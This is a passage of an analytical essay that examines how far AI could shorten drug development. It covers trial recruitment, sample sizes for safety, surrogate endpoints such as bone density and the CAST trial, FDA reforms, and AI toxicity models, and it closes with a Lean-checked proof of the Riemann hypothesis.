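| Recruitment for a trial | 16.3 months (2025) | Statistical and administrative |
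| Treatment and follow-up | Weeks to years, depending on the disease | Biological and statistical |
| Closing the data after the last patient's last visit | 36 days (2014–2018) | Administrative |
| Gap between phases 2 and 3 | 17 months, where there is one (2008–2018) | Mostly administrative |
| Regulatory review | 11.7 months (2014–2018) | Administrative |

Recruitment time depends partly on how many patients a trial needs, which depends on the size of the treatment's effect. It also depends on how quickly those patients can be found, an administrative problem that has become harder. *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* (Brøgger-Mikkelsen, Zibert and colleagues, 2022) found that median recruitment time for companies' phase 3 trials rose from 13 months to 18 over that period. In the last four years of the period, a typical hospital or clinic enrolled one patient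 every two and a half months. AI could search medical records for people who qualify, and this may be where it can save the most time in a trial.

The gap between phases looks even easier to shorten. Executives interviewed by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development blamed it on slow exchanges with regulators, indecision inside companies and poor planning. One company estimated that settling the phase 3 protocol after meeting regulators took four to five months. Some of the gap is manufacturing time, since making the commercial version of a drug in quantity can take months or years. But 18% of the programmes had no gap because their phases overlapped.

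Business Wire reported in April 2025 that all the gaps in a programme totalled about 17 months, down from 32 in 2022. The total then grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

These numbers give a rough estimate of how much time better organisation could save. In a 120-month programme with 20 months of gaps and three trials that each need 16 months to recruit, halving the gaps and recruitment time would cut the total to 86 months. Removing both completely would cut it to 52 months, making the programme 2.3 times faster. The averages come from different sets of drugs, so this shows only the scale of the saving. Some of the remaining 52 months could also be shortened, but most of the treatment and follow-up time could not.

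Changing a rule can save time without any AI. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the researchers have notified the regulator. In the United States, the FDA also reviews the plans. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* reports that industry leaders estimate Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as US sites, though the estimate comes from informal interviews.

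### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that don't work very well. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large trials to find out whether it is worth taking. A drug that works extremely well needs a smaller trial and is easier for regulators to approve. He therefore thinks such a drug could go through the whole process in about a year. That would leave time for several attempts within the five to ten years in which he expects AI to transform medicine.

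Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and more numerous, disputes this in her 2026 essay. She criticises Amodei for predicting one-year trials in an interview, but her quotation merges two speakers. In the transcript of *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel supposes that trials take a year, while Amodei says only that they will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". It is still fair to criticise Amodei for the one-year figure, since it appears in his own 2024 essay.

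Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. AI may design drugs that are more likely to work, but researchers still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for results.

Her main example is osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on them predict unusually well which drugs will work. Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk and depend partly on who happens to fall, so researchers wait years for enough of them. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

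The example shows that a drug can be very likely to work and still be slow to test. It doesn't cover the case Amodei has in mind, a drug that works far better. The formula used earlier for heart attacks can separate the effect of a drug's chance of working from the effect of how well it works. Suppose 1% of untreated patients break a hip each year, and half the people in a three-year trial receive the new drug.

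| Hip fractures prevented | Fractures needed | People needed for three years | Smallest risk that the trial could rule out if no user suffered the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,783 | 133,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 30% | 331 | 13,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 50% | 88 | 3,900 | 1 in 650 |
| 80% | 17 | 940 | 1 in 160 |

A drug that prevents 30% of fractures needs a trial about as large as the one Teslo describes, even if everyone is certain beforehand that it works. The arithmetic supports Amodei on this point, because a drug that prevents 80% needs a fourteenth as many people. Alternatively, researchers could test the more effective drug in 2,800 people and finish in a year, if it strengthens bone quickly enough.

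In practice the saving would be smaller. Patients at high risk usually already have a treatment, so a trial has to compare the new drug with that treatment. If the existing drug prevents half of all fractures, the trial needs twice as many people to observe the same number of fractures. Some diseases also progress too slowly for a large effect to show within a year. Teslo's most extreme case is ageing, where proving that a drug extends life could mean following people for decades.

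*An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* provides limited evidence on how much strong effects have shortened development so far. It found that cancer drugs that shrank tumours in a larger share of phase 1 patients tended to reach approval faster. The correlation was only −0.29, so response rates explained about 8% of the variation in development time. This suggests other factors mattered more, although few of those drugs worked as well as the ones Amodei imagines.

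### Why does a large benefit not shrink the safety sample?

The last column of the table shows how a small trial can miss a drug's harms. How often a drug injures the liver has nothing to do with how well it prevents fractures. If none of 6,500 people taking the drug suffers a particular harm, researchers can rule out a risk above one in 2,200. With 470 people, they can rule out only a risk above one in 160, so a drug that harmed one user in 200 could easily look safe. Researchers can prove the benefit of a more effective drug sooner and with fewer people, but they will know less about its harms at that point.

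For very effective drugs, the size and length of a trial would therefore depend on safety requirements. A trial of 940 people would prove the benefit, but the 1995 guideline recommends roughly 1,500 people for a long-term drug like this one. The guideline's year of treatment alone would take up Amodei's whole year, leaving no time to recruit patients or analyse results.

Teslo mentions that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. Stopping early helps patients in the comparison group, who can then take the drug, but it also ends the fair comparison that would have revealed any harms that appear later.

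One reader's reply to Teslo, published by Asimov Press, goes further than Amodei. It argues that if a drug left every patient perfectly healthy within a few months, nobody would need 15 years of studies to establish that it was effective and safe. Such results would show that the drug was effective, but they could not rule out delayed harm. The five children who developed leukaemia after gene therapy for SCID-X1 had all benefited from it first. People might reasonably use such a drug anyway because they judge the disease to be worse than the unknown risk, but they would be accepting that risk without knowing its size.

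### What does a better success rate save?

Teslo is right that a better success rate doesn't shorten a trial, but it can shorten the search for a treatment. If one candidate in ten works and companies test them one after another, finding one that works takes ten attempts on average. If half work, it takes two. A better success rate saves less time when companies test many candidates at once, as they do for common diseases.

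The length of trials also affects which diseases get tested treatments. Teslo cites a study of cancer research that estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. If AI makes treatments cheap to design but trials stay slow, companies may concentrate on diseases whose treatments can be tested quickly and neglect conditions that need longer trials, such as osteoporosis and ageing.

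AI also needs results from patients to design better drugs. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* illustrates this with CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, engineer them to attack cancer and return them to the body. The first versions killed tumour cells well in the laboratory, but small trials, usually with fewer than ten people, showed that in patients the cells recognised the cancer but soon faded. Researchers added a second activating signal, and in 2011 they reported that the new cells had multiplied more than a thousandfold in patients. The FDA approved the first CAR-T therapy in 2017, more than a decade after the first human tests.

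A clever enough AI might have made one of those rounds unnecessary. Immunologists already knew that these cells need a second signal to keep working, so the flaw was arguably predictable. But even the designers were surprised by how well such a small dose worked, and it is hard to see how anyone could have confidently predicted that without treating a patient.

### Why were the COVID-19 vaccines so fast?

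Amodei's best example of a fast trial is the COVID-19 vaccines, which he says took nine months. Moderna's timetable fits that figure if you count from the first volunteer.

| Step | Date in 2020 | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists settle the vaccine's design | 13 January | 2 days after China shared the virus's genome |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 9 weeks |
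| Phase 3 begins | 27 July | 19 weeks |
| Moderna announces the first phase 3 results | 16 November | 16 weeks |
| FDA authorises emergency use | 18 December | 5 weeks |

Designing Moderna's vaccine took two days out of more than eleven months, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved almost no time. Development was faster than usual because governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and Moderna began later trial phases before earlier ones had finished. Moderna also enrolled 30,000 people in about three months, which shows how quickly a trial can recruit when the public is eager and money is plentiful.

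The vaccine also had the two advantages that an osteoporosis drug lacks, because it worked extremely well and the illness was common. In the trial's final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with COVID-19, compared with 11 in the vaccine group. If the virus had been rare that autumn, testing the same vaccine would have taken much longer.

Amodei writes that approval should arguably have taken only about two months. But two months after the first dose, phase 3 had not begun, so nobody knew whether the vaccine prevented illness. Regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels, or on trials that deliberately infected volunteers. They would also have had less safety evidence than the FDA wanted, which was two months of follow-up after the last dose for at least half of the phase 3 participants.

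Even the full trial was too small to reveal the myocarditis that appeared in 2021. About 15,000 people in it received the vaccine. By June 2021, American officials had found 63 cases per million second doses among boys aged 12 to 17. At that rate, researchers would have expected about one case in the trial even if everyone vaccinated had been a boy of that age.

### How have AI-designed drugs done so far?

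The clearest gains have come before trials begin. Insilico Medicine reported taking 18 months from the start of its search to find the candidate now called rentosertib, a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Hebenstreit and colleagues compare this with the usual five or six years.

The trials of Insilico's drug moved more slowly. The first volunteer took it in late 2021, and Insilico announced the results of a phase 2a trial in November 2024. That trial treated 71 patients in China for only 12 weeks, so most of the three years was spent on other steps. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years.

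No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. AIAIAI.FYI lists zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, as the closest, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because researchers at Nimbus found it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation. Other candidates have failed, including one dropped by its developer in phase 1 and another that failed in phase 2a.

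*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with similar programmes that didn't use AI. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase 1, substantially more than in the comparison group. They did about as well as the others in phase 2, and too few have been through phase 3 to judge. The number of programmes is small, and companies that build themselves around AI may differ from others in ways that also affect success.

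Phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate a drug, so the result suggests that AI is helping to design molecules that people tolerate better, but not yet that it is better at choosing which biological targets they should act on. Most drugs fail later, when researchers test whether they treat the disease. By the FDA's figures, even if every candidate passed phase 1, only about 9% would pass both phase 2 and phase 3.

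Trials have not become faster overall either. Roland reports that drug development slowed notably in 2025 because trials took longer and the gaps between them grew. This slowdown mostly reflects drugs that entered trials before recent advances in AI, so it is weak evidence about what today's models could do. But it does show that faster design has not yet sped up the rest of the process.

### What has FDA changed?

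The FDA has recently done more to speed up its reviews than to shorten trials. In July 2026 it quickly approved Merck's cholesterol pill Lipfendra under a voucher programme that Fidler (2026) calls controversial in *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill*. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, set up the programme in 2025 to give selected drugs a decision within one or two months. Based on the Tufts averages of 89.8 months for trials and 11.7 for review, cutting review to two months would shorten the total by about 10%.

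Drugs with other kinds of priority status also get through development somewhat faster. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found that drugs for rare diseases spent a median of 7.2 years in clinical development with breakthrough or fast-track status, and 8.2 years without it. FDA gives that status to drugs that already look promising, so the status may not explain the whole one-year difference. One cancer drug, adagrasib, needed only 2.9 years, with the help of accelerated approval.

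Two other changes affect the evidence companies must provide. In April 2025 FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and some other drugs, and replace it with methods such as computer models and laboratory-grown tissue. This could save months before the first human dose. In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, a senior FDA official, announced that the agency would normally ask for one pivotal trial, with supporting evidence, instead of the traditional two.

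Amodei wants reform to go further. He told Patel that AI will produce more drugs than the approval process can handle, and that rules written for drugs that barely work may be unnecessary for drugs whose benefits are obvious. It is unclear how quickly the FDA will move. Makary has left, and Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its own AI plans uncertain.

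Requiring one pivotal trial instead of two will probably save more money than time, because companies often run the two simultaneously. It could save time indirectly, since trials compete for the same patients. But it reduces the evidence on safety unless the remaining trial is larger. If a drug harms one in 1,000 people who take it, two trials that each give it to 1,000 people have a 14% chance of showing no cases of that harm, compared with 37% for one such trial.

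## Can an early marker or a prediction replace the wait?

When an outcome takes ten years to measure, a trial may be able to measure an earlier one instead. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of early HER2-positive breast cancer treated with a targeted drug after surgery. It takes about 13 years for 20% of these patients to die, but about six for 20% to have died or had the cancer return. A trial that counts recurrences as well as deaths could therefore finish in about half the time.

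Shorter trials also attract investment. The study of cancer research that Teslo cites found that the FDA accepted short-term surrogate endpoints for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers, but only about half of those in solid tumours. Blood cancers received 112% more private research investment, which the study attributed to the shorter path to market.

Researchers can also avoid the wait by testing on animals or cells, using a computer's prediction, or deliberately infecting volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. These methods save time only if the quick result reliably predicts the slow one.

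### What makes a surrogate valid?

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for reporting trials, defines validation as determining whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate marker predicts its effect on the outcome that matters. When that outcome is survival, treatments that improve the marker more must also improve survival more, and it is not enough to show that patients with a better marker live longer.

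Researchers can check whether a marker is linked to survival in a single group of patients, but they need several randomised trials to check whether treatments' effects on the marker are linked to their effects on survival. This is because each comparison of treatments gives only one pair of effects, one on the marker and one on survival. Researchers then calculate R², the share of the variation in the effects on survival that the effects on the marker explain. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

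Buyse and colleagues compare two markers used in breast cancer trials.

| Marker | Outcome | Trials (patients) | Link among patients | R² across trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer returns or patient dies, HER2-positive disease | Death | 8 (21,480) | Correlation of 0.90 | 0.85 |
| No cancer left in the tissue removed at surgery | Cancer returns or worsens, or patient dies | 12 (11,955) | 56% lower rate of bad outcomes | 0.03 |

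Patients with no cancer left at surgery did much better than the others. But a new treatment's success in raising the number of such patients barely predicted whether it would prevent relapses. The 12 trials compared very different treatments, so they may understate how well the marker works for any one type of treatment. The 0.85 for the other marker excludes one trial that didn't fit the pattern.

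A marker can fail in this way for several reasons. Patients with milder disease tend to respond well to treatment and also to live longer, so response and survival go together even if neither causes the other. Doctors may also give stronger drugs after surgery to patients who still have cancer, which helps them catch up. And a treatment can affect survival in ways that have nothing to do with the marker. The last problem is easiest to see in an equation:

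*effect on outcome = (effect on marker × effect of marker on outcome) + effect by all other routes*

A correlation between marker and outcome doesn't establish how much changing the marker would help, and it provides no information about the other routes.

A surrogate can also become less valid over time. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until a tumour grew used to predict survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that patients now have more effective drugs to take once their tumour grows, so delaying its growth makes less difference to how long they live.

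### CAST: drugs that improved the marker and raised deaths

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption with encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

Patients first tried a drug, and only those whose extra heartbeats it suppressed entered the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded to the drug, judging by the marker.

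In 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial because too many patients on the drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
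| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

In the trial, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 people who took them, or about five per 100. Suppressing the extra beats might still have helped a little, but if it prevented one death per 100 patients, the drugs must have caused about six per 100 in other ways.

Non-fatal problems, such as fainting, new heart attacks and dangerous rhythms that patients survived, were equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the harm either. Only counting deaths did. That took less than a year of follow-up on average, so relying on the marker had saved little time.

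### Harms outside the marker's reach

In CAST, the drugs harmed the organ they were supposed to protect, but harm often appears elsewhere in the body. Merck spent 12 years developing the osteoporosis drug odanacatib and tested it in more than 16,000 women. According to *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from the American think tank IFP, the drug met its effectiveness goals, but Merck abandoned it after an analysis showed a higher risk of stroke.

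Bone density can't show whether a drug raises the risk of stroke, and a trial that uses it as an endpoint may be too small to detect the risk by counting strokes. Suppose 0.5% of untreated women have a stroke each year and a drug raises that rate by 40%. Analysts would need about 370 strokes to detect the increase, by the formula used earlier for heart attacks. A two-year trial of 1,000 women would record about 12, while a trial of 16,000 women would record 370 in just under four years.

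Idelalisib, a drug for blood cancers, was approved before such a harm emerged. In an early trial without a comparison group, it shrank tumours in 57% of 125 patients with slow-growing lymphomas, according to *Targeting PI3Kδ in cancer*. FDA approved it in July 2014. *Management of Gastro-Intestinal Toxicity of the Pi3 Kinase Inhibitor* describes a later randomised trial in which patients on the drug had more toxicity and more deaths, and a 2018 FDA safety alert about infections and immune reactions. The approvals for two types of lymphoma ended in February 2022, more than seven years after they began. Tumour scans had correctly measured the drug's effect on tumours but could not reveal that it made infections more dangerous.

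### How have approvals based on surrogates turned out?

The most recent large cohort is in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), which followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. By the end of November 2024, the FDA had converted 51 (57%) to regular approval, 16 (18%) had left the market, and 23 (26%) were still waiting for confirmatory trials.

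| Did patients live longer? | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 27 | 30% |
| No benefit found | 30 | 33% |
| Unknown | 33 | 37% |

The drugs extended life in slightly fewer than half of the 57 uses with known survival results. The true share may be higher, because a trial can miss a survival benefit if the trial is too small or if patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug. Some drugs that don't extend life still help patients feel better.

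Regular approval is weak evidence that a surrogate correctly predicted patient benefit. Of the 51 converted uses, only 25 had evidence of longer survival, and FDA converted the other 26 based on surrogates again. Better evidence seldom comes later. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined 77 confirmatory trials for drugs approved from 1992 to 2021. Twenty-five had shown a survival benefit by the time of conversion, and only seven more did over a median of five further years. Nine had shown improved quality of life by conversion, and four more did later.

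Early access nevertheless helped many people. Naci and colleagues estimate that about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received these drugs early and gained 76,000 years of life in total. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. But 17% of the patients took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn, and four of the uses probably shortened lives. Waiting for survival data on every drug would have spared patients the bad ones, but they would also have lost most of the benefit of the three best.

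When a surrogate turns out to be wrong, much of the wait happens after approval instead of before it. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports 31 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs that had been withdrawn by August 2025. Twenty-three of them had relied on trials without a comparison group, and these were withdrawn after five years on average, with a range of 1.3 to 10.1 years.

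FDA can require a confirmatory trial after an accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a study of cancer approvals that found that a growing number of regular approvals rest on weaker evidence. The researchers object to giving regular approval based on surrogates because it "removes the safety net of confirmatory trials". Without such a trial, nobody may ever learn whether the surrogate correctly predicted benefit to patients.

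### Twelve years to qualify bone density

Bone density shows how long it can take to establish a surrogate even when the necessary data already exist. Doctors have measured it routinely since the 1980s, and almost every osteoporosis trial records it. In 2013 academics started a project called SABRE to test whether changes in bone density could stand in for fractures. The FDA accepted the marker on 19 December 2025.

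| Period | Main work | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | Finding and combining data on more than 150,000 people from 50 trials | Mostly administrative |
| 2018–2020 | Completing and publishing the main analyses | Scientific |
| 2018–2022 | Agreeing with FDA on the evidence it needed | Administrative and scientific |
| 2022–2025 | Final submission and FDA's decision | Mostly administrative |

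SABRE's leaders told IFP that the slowest part was gathering the data. Companies had merged or sold the rights to their drugs, so the researchers had to find out who held each dataset and negotiate its release. They did this alongside their regular jobs and had about $2 million over more than a decade, which is less than 1% of what one large fracture trial can cost. FDA then missed its January 2025 target by 11 months.

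Some of the time with FDA went into real scientific questions, since this was the first surrogate to go through the agency's new qualification process. Still, most of the 12 years look avoidable. AI could help clean and combine old datasets, though it can't make a company release them. Nobody could have shortened the decades of waiting for fractures, but other researchers had finished that wait before SABRE began.

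The analysis supported bone density as a marker. For both spine and non-spine fractures, at least one measure of bone density had an R² above 0.65, a common threshold for a strong surrogate. R² was lower for hip fractures, partly because they are rarer.

FDA (2025) qualified the change in hip density over 24 months as a marker. Trials that count fractures take two to five years, so the marker saves at most three years and sometimes no time at all. It reduces the number of participants far more, since IFP's sources expect trials of 500 to 1,000 people instead of more than 10,000. A shorter wait may be possible, because *Treatment-Related Changes in Total Hip Bone Mineral Density Are Applicable to Trials* (2025) reports that changes after 12 months were also strongly associated with fracture risk.

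FDA had reason to be careful, because in an earlier trial fluoride made bones denser without reducing fractures. It changed the bone mineral and left the bone more brittle. IFP considers fluoride an exception, since nearly all other osteoporosis drugs work through the cells that build and remove bone, and today's animal tests would probably catch the problem. That is a good reason to trust bone density to predict fractures for drugs that work through those cells, but a drug that affected bone strength in some new way would need its own evidence.

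### Animals, tissues and deliberate infection

Animal studies can shorten a wait because animals age faster than people. A mouse lives two or three years, so researchers can observe the effects of a lifetime of exposure in that time. How much researchers learn depends on how closely the animal resembles a patient. Rats without ovaries are a good guide to osteoporosis drugs, but the mice that developed tumours after AAV gene therapy were a poor guide to the size of the risk in children.

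Testing on human cells and laboratory-grown tissues avoids the problem of differences between species, but it leaves out most of the body. A dish of liver cells can show that a drug poisons the liver, but not that it causes strokes. Tissue that survives for only a few weeks in the laboratory also can't be exposed to a drug for ten years. The FDA has issued draft guidance to help companies validate such methods as replacements for animal tests.

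Human challenge trials, which deliberately expose volunteers to a disease, remove a different delay, the wait for enough participants to catch it naturally. Moderna's COVID-19 trial needed 30,000 people because only a small share of them would catch the disease. Suppose researchers had instead exposed 30 vaccinated and 30 unvaccinated volunteers to the virus, and half of the unvaccinated group fell ill. That would be about 15 cases, compared with one or two in the vaccinated group if the vaccine were 90% effective. The result could be ready within weeks.

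Such trials are acceptable only for infections that doctors can treat or that are very unlikely to harm the volunteers, who are usually young and healthy. Researchers are therefore using protection against a mild infection in a 25-year-old as a surrogate for protection against severe illness in an 80-year-old. Thirty vaccinated people also provide almost no evidence about safety, because a harm that none of them suffers could still affect nearly one person in ten. To learn whether protection lasts five years, researchers still have to wait five years before exposing anyone.

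### Can AI predict toxicity?

ToxPredictor, an AI system from 2025, predicts whether a drug will injure the liver. Its developers exposed human liver cells to 300 compounds at several concentrations and measured how the cells' gene activity changed. The model combines those changes with data on how much of each drug reaches the bloodstream.

The developers tested it on compounds kept out of training. According to *Machine Learning for Screening Bioactive Compounds in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, it identified 29 of 33 harmful compounds and cleared all 14 safe ones. It also flagged several drugs that had recently failed in phase 3 trials after animal studies had not shown the danger.

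This test checked the model against human outcomes, but it was small. The model gave no false alarms among 14 safe compounds, yet its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new drugs injure the liver. The model would catch about 88 of them but might also flag as many as about 170 harmless drugs, in which case only about a third of its warnings would be correct.

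In *Capturing Unanticipated Drug Toxicities Using an Ensemble Machine Learning Approach*, Zatorski and Schlessinger (2025) attempted a broader task, predicting which drugs would leave the market because of toxicity. Their model used a drug's chemistry and the proteins it acts on, but no data from human trials, and was right 92% of the time. They divided known drugs into ten groups and tested the model on each group after training it on the other nine.

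That method can make prediction look easier than it is. The training set may include close relatives of the drug being tested, even some that came later, whereas a developer in 2026 has no data on the drugs of 2036. A harder test would be to train the model only on drugs approved before 2005 and use it to predict what happened to later ones. Withdrawals also depend partly on regulators' decisions, so a model trained on them picks up patterns in regulation as well as biology.

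*Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) describes another gap in the data. Chemists have long avoided certain kinds of molecule because they looked dangerous, so no test results exist for them. AI systems that generate new molecules can now propose these kinds. A safety model that does very well on the compounds chemists chose to test may still be unreliable on these.

Statisticians can often correct for uneven testing by giving more weight to results from the kinds of compound that researchers seldom tested. If chemists tested one in ten compounds of some kind, each result counts ten times. This doesn't work for kinds they never tested, because there are no results to weight. Dunn and Beltran therefore recommend finding out why compounds are missing from the data and running new experiments where the gap matters. They also note that an avoided molecule isn't necessarily dangerous,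 since chemists may have rejected it for reasons that no longer apply.

### Virtual cells and ageing clocks

A virtual cell is a computer model that simulates how a living cell responds to a drug or a genetic change. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei's essay, argues that building one first requires faster experiments and better measurements. McCarty gives the example of a simple question, whether a bacterium will make a working protein if a scientist gives it a particular plant gene. When he wrote, the only way to find out was usually to try it.

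AI has advanced a great deal since then, and researchers can check its predictions about cells quickly. Human cells divide about once a day, so a laboratory can test thousands of predictions within weeks and use the errors to improve the model. Predictions about patients improve more slowly. Even a perfect simulation of a liver cell over one week would leave out the immune system and the other organs, and it wouldn't cover the following ten years.

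It could take decades to show that a treatment for ageing extends life, and biological-age clocks might shorten that wait. A clock is a statistical model, often built with machine learning, that uses measurements such as chemical marks on DNA to estimate how far a person has aged. If a drug slowed the rise in people's estimated age within a year, researchers might not have to wait for deaths.

Developers can test an aging clock on stored blood from people whose later deaths are on record. If the clock predicts those deaths, it passes the easier test, which is whether clock readings are linked to survival among patients. Grey hair would pass too, since people with grey hair die sooner on average, but dyeing it doesn't extend their lives. To use a clock as an endpoint, developers also have to show that treatments which slow it extend life by a corresponding amount.

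That requires several trials in which treatments extended life, and no trial has yet shown that a drug aimed at ageing itself does so. Researchers could use frozen blood from old trials of drugs that reduce deaths from heart disease, and check whether the clocks slowed in the groups that lived longer. If they did, that would support using clocks to assess similar drugs, but it would be weaker support for using them to assess a different kind of treatment, such as one that reprogrammed a patient's cells.

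### Checking a ten-year prediction without waiting ten years

The same problem affects any new predictor of distant outcomes. Suppose an AI model uses blood taken a month after treatment to predict who will have heart failure ten years later. Testing it on new patients takes ten years. But if a trial that began in 2010 kept blood samples and followed its patients, researchers can run the model on those samples and check its predictions the same day, provided the model wasn't trained on data from those patients.

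However, old trials are scarce, which limits how far AI can search them for new surrogates. Suppose a model examines 10,000 markers unrelated to the outcome across 12 trials. By chance alone, about 15 of them will have an R² above 0.65, the threshold that SABRE used as a guide. Adding more patients to the same 12 trials would not help, because each trial would still provide only one comparison. Researchers need further trials to distinguish real surrogates from chance correlations.

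There are no old samples from people who took a new class of treatment. Records of earlier patients can show how a disease normally develops, and so whether a marker usually precedes it, but not what effects the treatment has other than through the marker. Buyse and colleagues likewise say that a surrogate that has worked for existing drugs may fail for a drug with a new mechanism.

Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing a marker close to the outcome, which leaves less room for other influences, but such a marker usually saves less time. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a cautious method that saves six months by using the change in kidney function after 18 months to predict the change after two years.

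Their method addresses the fact that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. It measures how much a marker helps in this way:

*usefulness = error when ignoring the marker − error when using it*

A negative value means that researchers would do better to ignore the marker. Because the data fit many possible relationships between the treated and untreated outcomes, Liu and colleagues choose the rule with the best worst-case performance across them. If the data don't rule out that the marker points the wrong way, the method gives it little or no weight.

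This protects against overconfidence, but it still requires a trial that measured both the marker and the final outcome. If people first receive a treatment in 2026, no such trial can have ten-year outcomes before 2036. Researchers could at least freeze blood samples from the first patients and then test any predictor invented in the meantime as soon as those outcomes arrive.

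## Which fields can AI speed up, and which must wait?

In some fields, the answer exists as soon as the work is done, and the only delay is the time someone takes to find or check it. AI should speed up these fields far more than fields like long-term drug safety, where the answer emerges only after years of use.

Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* uses Amdahl's law to illustrate how the possible speedup differs between fields. If AI can take over 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, even infinitely fast AI would make mathematics at most ten times faster. If it can take over 30% of what slows down commercial aviation, the limit is about 1.4 times. These percentages are guesses. The other 70% in aviation includes thousands of hours of physical tests, but also delays from certification, new production lines and the cost of replacing whole fleets. More money or different rules could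 partly shorten the last three.

Four questions help to separate the waits that would remain from those that would not.

1. **Does the thing itself contain the answer, or does only the world reveal it?** A proof contains everything needed to judge it. A six-year-old's adult income doesn't exist yet.
2. **Can researchers physically hasten the process?** Heat makes plastic age faster, but nothing makes a child grow up faster.
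3. **Can trials run side by side?** A laboratory can test a thousand battery cells at once, while the world has only one ozone layer.
4. **How many rounds must follow one another?** If each design depends on the results of the last, the waits add up.

For a single project, the answers combine roughly like this:

*remaining wait = rounds in sequence × time per round ÷ physical speed-up*

Suppose a new plastic takes eight years to crack outdoors, a test chamber ages it 16 times faster, and engineers need four rounds of testing to get the recipe right. They would wait 4 × 8 ÷ 16, or two years, for the results. If they test enough recipes side by side to need only two rounds, the wait falls to one year. When examining the thing itself is enough to get the answer, each round takes only as long as the examination.

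### Mathematics: 167 years to find, a day to check

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had discovered by working with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He did not publish an ordinary paper with it, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

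Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the code had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. About an hour and a half later, Lean's kernel, the small program that checks whether each step is valid, had accepted them all. A separate checker, written independently in another programming language, went through the whole proof in 28 minutes.

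*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. It confirms that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Computers can do most of this checking, but people have to judge whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Experts had already vetted this one because it was part of Mathlib.

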